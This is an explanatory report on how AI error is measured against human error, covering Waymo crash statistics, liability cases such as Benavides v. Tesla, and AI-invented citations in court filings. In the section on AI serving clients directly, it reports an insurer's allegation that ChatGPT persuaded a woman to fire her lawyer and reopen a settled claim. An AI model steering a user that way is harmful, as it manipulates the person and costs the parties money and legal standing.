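The human crash rate depends heavily on where people drive. Waymo's published estimates for human drivers are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, and 1.95 in Phoenix. An average Phoenix driver would look 71% safer than an average San Francisco driver without being any better at driving. To account for this, Waymo uses human crash records from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

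Reporting rules also differ. Waymo must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, about even minor contact, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't tell the police about 60–70% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. Researchers therefore focus on outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. For injuries, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

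A comparison can also mislead if it confuses crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look over 70% more dangerous if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

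Insurance claims are another basis for comparison. Police data usually count every vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it. Third-party liability claims come from people who say the insured vehicle harmed them or their property, so they reflect fault more closely. They exclude harm that nobody claims for, and people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour.

### Waymo's results and the insurers' studies

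By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 182 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected. With so few serious crashes, the exact reduction is uncertain, but it is probably at least 85%. The count could also rise, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity.

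Waymo funds this research, and its employees wrote the papers. A peer-reviewed journal published them, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo also releases the data so that others can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and that estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

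The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with those human drivers actually reported. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, with Waymo's rate based on roughly 50 million miles. People fail to report many crashes that they should, so the method probably understates Waymo's advantage. The researchers still relied on Waymo for some of the mileage data.

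The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78 for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from having newer vehicles.

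| Study | Driverless miles | What it counts | Reduction | Who did or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% | Waymo |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% | |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | Car insurers |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% | Swiss Re with Waymo |
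| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% | |

The studies disagree more about individual cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. Part of the gap probably comes from the human data, even though driving has the best-measured human baseline of any AI task. San Francisco police seldom write reports on crashes without injuries, so the human rate for all crashes looks too low there, while the rate for injury crashes is more reliable. Waymo also gives extra weight to the busy districts where it drives most, which raises the human rate.

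Waymo's remaining crashes differ from those of human drivers. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better driving by Waymo's software may therefore do little to prevent most of the remaining crashes.

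### Why deaths take longer to judge

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about three deaths in 275 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that it is safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years.

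Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, a distance Waymo passed years ago.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles, 3.7 million short of the 275 million needed. They drive millions of miles a week, so they almost certainly passed that distance in July. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, killing a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but studies that count every crash regardless of fault would include this one. The distance needed rises to about 435 million miles after one fatal crash and about 578 million after two.

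The distance also depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a fleet would need to drive only 224 million miles without a death. These national rates cover rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so neither distance is right for a city taxi service.

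Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers is easier than measuring how much safer it is. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with a death rate near the human one would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before that rate could be estimated to within 20%. Waymo has driven about 3% of that distance. For now, the best evidence on deaths is indirect and comes from the large drop in serious injuries.

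### Three legal standards

*Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by the legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, proposes that courts judge a driverless car as they would a person, by asking whether a reasonable human driver would have done the same thing. The law would treat the computer as a driver with a duty of care, and the manufacturer would pay if the computer drove negligently. A good average would be no defence, because a person who runs a stop sign and hits someone is negligent even after 30 years of perfect driving, and the same would be true of a car with millions of safe miles. The computer would not be negligent if no reasonable driver could have avoided the crash.

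Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a human standard before the car reaches the road. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall through their use. The phrase comes from existing British law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The standard therefore excludes the drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers who make the average worse.

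The average crash rate can be much higher than the rate for careful drivers. Suppose careless drivers account for 10% of all miles and half of all crashes. Careful drivers then cover the other 90% of miles and have the other half of the crashes, so their crash rate is 56% of the average. A car that crashes 30% less often than the average driver would still crash more often than careful drivers do.

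Nobody can measure this baseline directly, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo has tried to simulate it instead, in a test the company designed itself. Its researchers reconstructed 16 fatal crashes and put a model of an unimpaired driver who always watched the road into each one. The model avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%), and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%).

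British law keeps this standard separate from compensation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software drove badly.

American courts can also treat the car as a defective product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida uses. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Neither test uses the human driver as its baseline, so a car that crashes half as often as people do could still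 be defective if a cheap design change would have made it safer.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury applied these product rules to Tesla in August 2025. The case is the clearest example of an American jury awarding damages for a failure of driving software, although the car was not driverless. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

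McGee settled separately. The claims against Tesla narrowed before the trial, when the judge dismissed those for negligent misrepresentation and for a manufacturing defect, as the law firm WSHB explains. That left defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three things it lacked:

- software that blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
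- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that jurors blamed Autopilot for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) adds that the plaintiffs also criticized the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's history of overstating what the system could do.

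The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate victims, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

The division of fault affects how much a company has reason to spend on safety. Suppose that the missing features would have cost $50 million across Tesla's fleet and prevented only this one crash. Under the Hand formula, Tesla should have added them, because they would have prevented $129 million of harm. But a company that expected to pay for only a third of that harm would have left them out, because they would have saved it only $42.6 million. Once punitive damages are included, adding the features would have been less expensive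 than leaving them out.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. As Marquette Law School points out, a driver who was 67% responsible for their own crash would recover nothing from Tesla in most states. The same design fault therefore costs the company much less when it kills the person behind the wheel. Jurors may also be inclined to blame the driver more than the car when both make mistakes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found this pattern in people's judgments of hypothetical deaths in cars under shared control.

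#### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case is pending there, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by what was known at the time. It also argues that the missing features had drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

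The argument about braking is serious, because reducing missed hazards usually increases false alarms, as with the eye-screening software. It applies less well to a block on using Autopilot outside its intended roads, because Tesla already knew which roads those were and the block would not have made the car brake for anything.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. A Florida bill to restrict manufacturers' liability for driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

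Even if the verdict stands, it is only one jury's award. California juries sided with Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023, and the company has since settled most suits before trial. One of the settled suits concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Tesla settled confidentially after the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Confidential settlements compensate victims, but other carmakers can't learn from them how much a similar fault would cost.

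None of these cases was decided on the basis of a crash rate. The Benavides jury decided that three particular features should have been in the car, without having to say how many crashes per million miles were too many.

### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people in China different levels of traffic risk and asked whether each was acceptable. Each respondent judged either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

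Waymo's figures for injury crashes imply that its cars are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the lower of these demands. The IIHS figure of 68% implies that they are about 3.2 times as safe, which would not meet it, and both results are far below 100 times. The survey also covered only a single, abstract level of risk, while Waymo's results range from 3 to 19 times as safe depending on which crashes are counted.

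*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, of the reasons behind such demands. People tend to trust algorithms less than they trust humans, and most believe they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. The researchers found both biases hard to correct.

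People also react differently to the same harm depending on whether a human or a machine was driving. In *Machines versus humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019), 1,267 participants in five experiments read about crashes involving either a self-driving or a human-driven car. They tended to rate the self-driving crash as more severe, even when the injuries were the same and another road user had caused the crash.

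Most of these answers come from people who have never ridden in a driverless car, and attitudes seem to soften with experience. In a field experiment by Xu and colleagues (2018), trust in an automated car rose among 300 Chinese students after they rode in it. Polls by GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, as Waymo's cars became a common sight. That rise may not be due to people riding in the cars, since Waymo's good record and the departure of a less popular rival could also explain it. Nationally, only 13% of drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier.

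In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A freeway ban without a crash

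In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

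Days later Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall addressed how the cars handled closed freeway lanes, and the other addressed cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. A recall of this kind is a software update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* had reported an earlier recall for much the same freeway problem, so the state had reason to doubt that another update would be enough.

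Four incidents without a reported injury thus took Waymo off the freeways, although its cars had been in about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Human drivers go into work zones too, and nearly 900 people die in American work-zone crashes each year. But a state that suspends a careless person's licence removes only that driver from the road, whereas Waymo's 4,488 cars all run the same software, so the state was in effect dealing with a single driver.

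Waymo's average was also less relevant to the freeway ban than it looks, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Nobody had yet shown that the cars were safer on freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

### Is any improvement on human drivers enough?

Supporters of early deployment argue that a driverless car should be allowed on the road as soon as it is safer than the average human driver, because delay leaves the more dangerous driver in charge. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars covered 10% of the miles and had 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled many possible futures and found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers generally saved more lives than waiting for nearly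 perfect ones, partly because the cars improved with use.

An average crash rate can obscure who bears the risk. A careful driver with half the average crash rate would be worse off in a car that is only 20% safer than average, and pedestrians and cyclists face the car's errors without having chosen it. These objections apply much less to Waymo than to a new company whose cars are only slightly safer than average. Waymo's injury-crash rate on surface streets is less than a fifth of the average human rate, so even the careful driver would be safer. It also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

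A stronger objection is that robotaxis can fail together, while human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road across the city and the company suspended its service. A faulty update can also reach every car in a fleet at once, and a long safety record is weaker evidence about new software than about old. At Waymo's usual rate, 5 million miles with a new version would produce about three injury crashes. If the update doubled the crash rate, there would be about seven, but a version as safe as the old one would also have at least seven about 5% of the time by chance. A serious fault could therefore spread to thousands of cars before the crash rate revealed it.

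Some errors also seem unacceptable because almost any attentive person would avoid them. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions in its recall filing. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked (see Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for the fix.

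A supporter of the cars can reply that the average already includes the harm from these errors, and that taking safer cars off the road would injure more people. That is a good argument against a total ban, but it doesn't excuse leaving a known fault in place. Even if its cars are safer than human drivers, Waymo must still make a repair that works for children at bus stops. California's order partly reflected this difference by closing the freeways to Waymo but leaving its cars on the city streets where their record is good.

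## Invented citations in court filings

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for every authority in it, whatever tool produced it. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case therefore cannot defend the mistake by showing that AI makes fewer errors than people do. The profession's formal tolerance for invented citations is close to zero, but by October 2026 courts around the world had written more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI had made up.

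The best-known of these decisions is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which arose from an injury claim against the airline. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He based his finding of bad faith on how the lawyers behaved after others questioned the cases.

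### The duty to check

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. This is a standard of care, not strict liability. But looking up a case takes minutes, so almost any reasonable inquiry would reveal that a case doesn't exist. Under the Hand formula, the burden of checking is so small that the law almost always requires it. Courts tolerate far more error in how lawyers read real cases, because careful lawyers disagree about what cases mean.

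State rules of professional conduct add duties of competence, candour and supervision. Lawyers must keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use. They may not knowingly misstate the law to a court, and must correct any misstatement they have made. Partners must take reasonable steps to ensure that their staff follow the rules. A lawyer who breaches these duties can lose their licence.

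The American Bar Association applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. Williams explains in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that the amount of checking the opinion calls for depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion doesn't specify what error rate would provide such a basis.

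England's High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), a ruling on two cases. In the first, a barrister and a law centre had relied on five fake authorities in a claim against a London council. Regan (2025) notes in *The insider* that nobody had an accepted explanation of where they came from. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that the leaders of firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure they do. It listed penalties ranging from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt of court and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did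 not start contempt proceedings.

### The count to October 2026

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main record of such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unproven. The database held 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, and 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 on 10 October.

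The total grew by about five cases a day from December to May and again from May to October, so growth seems to have become steady after the explosive growth of 2025. Some of the additions were older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) dates 1,264 of the 2,203 cases to 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, which is 227 more than the database held in late December. The pace may also partly reflect how quickly Charlotin can find and enter decisions.

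The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%), and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Two months before *Mata*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission co-written with ChatGPT. Among the American cases, Vaquill counted 885 entries for people representing themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

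Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers (27%) record a penalty of more than a dollar. The median is $3,000, and some of these sums are opponents' legal fees. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries. The largest sum involving an American lawyer is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

### Errors that never reach the database

Nobody knows how many filings contain AI research, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) used the database to count 524 American cases in 2025. About 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts that year, so even if all 524 had been among them, they would have made up fewer than one in 1,000.

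A fake citation enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If 1,000 filings with fakes reach the database each year, but those are only one in ten, the true number is 10,000. Better detection could therefore raise the count even if lawyers became more careful. MPR News (2025) reports that Charlotin suspects there are many more cases than the database holds.

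Wider use of AI also raises the number of invented citations. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The number of fakes could have grown a great deal even if each user of AI made mistakes as often as before.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained invented citations and misquotations. Insurance Journal reports that the firm had AI policies and required training, but the people who prepared the motion had not followed the policies. A second review also missed the errors. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found them. Sullivan & Cromwell re-reviewed its other filings in the case and reported no further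 errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

The incident is good evidence that money, training and a second reader don't guarantee a filing without errors. It is little help in estimating how often large firms make such errors, since the database does not record firm size. Large firms also tend to face opponents who can afford to check every citation, so courts may learn of a higher share of these firms' mistakes. Written policies have failed at other firms too. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm required AI output to be independently verified.

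### How often the tools are wrong

An early Stanford study found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, although their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The products have changed since. Rates in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because the tests count different things.

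The most direct evidence comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation counted as an error if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The error rate fell from around 25% for the early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. The newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

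AI has done better than lawyers at a different task, answering legal research questions. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal questions without knowing who or what had written them. Four AI products scored 74–78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged about 80% and the lawyers 71%, a figure from a Business Wire release promoting one of the products.

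The comparison with lawyers has weaknesses. Lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which could lose marks for leaving out part of the expected response. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, so those in the results may be better than average. But even if the lawyers were as accurate as the AI, about one in five of their answers would have been wrong or incomplete. The legal profession tolerates almost no invented cases, but it apparently accepts a much higher rate of ordinary research error.

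The AI tools from the two largest legal research companies did badly on a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about which states had particular unemployment insurance rules. Westlaw's AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules on the answer key but also reported many that weren't there, while Lexis+ missed 71% of the rules on the key. The researchers' own tool scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected omissions by the government lawyers who had compiled the key. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so those tools may be more accurate than reported.

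The measured error rate depends as much on what is counted as on the task. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that look up legal texts before answering. Between 8% and 48% of the systems' answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. On European data protection law, only 1.5% of the claims from one of the best systems had this problem, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20% of the answers had at least one. These were research systems using models from 2025 and earlier, and none of the tests here covers the strongest models of late 2026.

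### Error rates by task

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that lawyers cannot follow Opinion 512 without better figures on AI tools' errors. The opinion lets lawyers vary how much they check according to the tool, but nobody publishes how often a given tool misquotes a source, invents a case or misses one. Williams proposes shared tests that report failure rates separately for each task and version of a tool. Lawyers would then set their own thresholds, and might accept a few bad citations in an exploratory memo but not in a brief.

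The proposal also includes measuring how serious each error is and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Suppose a tool invents 5% of its citations and omits an important case from 5% of its briefs. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch nearly all the invented ones, but nothing in the brief will point to the missing case. After review, the rate of invented citations is close to zero, while nearly 5% of briefs still omit an important case. Court rules concentrate on invented citations, which are easier to catch.

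Published error rates would probably change little for invented citations in filed briefs. If a tool invented only one citation in 1,000, the lawyer would still be responsible for that one, and looking it up would still take little time. The figures would be more useful where checking takes almost as long as redoing the work, as in summarising thousands of documents. But Williams does not say how to choose a threshold, and a client might choose a stricter one than a lawyer on a fixed fee.

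### Stable rules, uneven penalties

Courts have not relaxed the rule. A New York policy that took effect in June 2026 offers judges a model rule under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reviewed it for fictitious material. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on candour to include a duty to verify citations. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring people to certify that a human had checked any AI text but decided against it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The court still fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 under its existing powers. Buying a specialist product does not excuse anyone either. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), another federal appeals court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted legal companies, after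 a lawyer admitted using one from Westlaw.

The heaviest penalties have grown since *Mata*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Both federal appeals courts said the lawyers could have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. The penalty therefore depends heavily on what a lawyer does after someone finds the error, and a lawyer who admits it at once may receive only a warning.

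Cases have become less likely to end in a fine. American courts imposed fines in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 cases in 2026 through late July (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Langham uses the same figures but sees judges losing patience. The share of people representing themselves barely changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. Courts are imposing about eight fines a month, as they did in 2025, while the number of cases a month has more than doubled.

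Fines this rare give a lawyer little financial reason to check citations. Suppose a lawyer saves $500 by not checking a brief that has a 50% chance of containing a fake citation, and the court learns of one fake in five. If 27% of the fakes the court learns of lead to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $81. Most lawyers presumably check anyway, because they care about their clients, their reputation and their licence.

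Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a brief doesn't check its citations, the other side and the court's clerks must do it. One judge called the result an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Courts can make the offender repay the other side, but collecting the money may take more work. In a case covered by Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the lawyers who had uncovered the fakes got what the judge called the "runaround" when they first tried to collect.

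Software could take over some of the checking. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors planted in legal briefs, and it was best at spotting cases that didn't exist. Its overall score implies around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so someone still had to look at each one. The same researchers suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts screen filings automatically and give the public free access to all opinions. Many opinions are available only through paid databases, so people without lawyers can't check what a chatbot tells them.

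### AI that serves clients directly

People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, and without AI they often have no help at all. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. People without lawyers may also get worse answers from AI than lawyers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a model is likely to accept a layperson's mistaken idea of the law and build on it. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer errors than those written from an ordinary citizen's. An error rate measured on lawyers' questions may therefore understate the rate for the public.

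American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. Software may generally provide information and blank forms, but advising someone on their own situation may count as unauthorised practice. The line is unclear and has moved before. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer as unauthorised practice. Within months the state legislature allowed such software, without requiring it to be accurate, as long as it stated conspicuously that it was no substitute for a lawyer. An appeals court then threw out the ban.

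Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer sued OpenAI in 2026 for the unauthorised practice of law. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer was her opponent and had to pay to answer her filings. If courts accept its theory, a developer could become liable for some of the costs that opponents now pay. But a ban on unlicensed practice applies to good advice as well as bad, so it would be a poor way to set an error rate.

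Consumer protection law comes closer to requiring evidence of accuracy. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In a settlement that became final in 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

England has instead licensed an AI-based firm, Garfield AI, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced the authorisation in May 2025. The software drafts letters and court documents, with prices starting at £2 for a polite reminder, and needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the firm must carry insurance. Its founders planned to check every document at first and later only a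 sample, much as Utah planned for prescription renewals.

The regulator announced no maximum error rate for Garfield, but it did say that the system would not propose case law, because the risk of hallucination was high. Small debt claims seldom need case law, so the restriction does little harm to clients, and it rules out the kind of error that got the lawyers in *Mata* into trouble. Garfield can still get a date or a sum of money wrong, and once its solicitors check only a sample, some of those mistakes will reach the debtor or the court before a solicitor sees them.

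## What government buyers demand

England's regulator set no maximum error rate for Garfield AI, but a government that buys an AI agent can write one into the contract. The US government has more bargaining power than almost any other customer, but its current rules on buying AI set no maximum and leave the choice to each agency.

### Contract terms that limit errors

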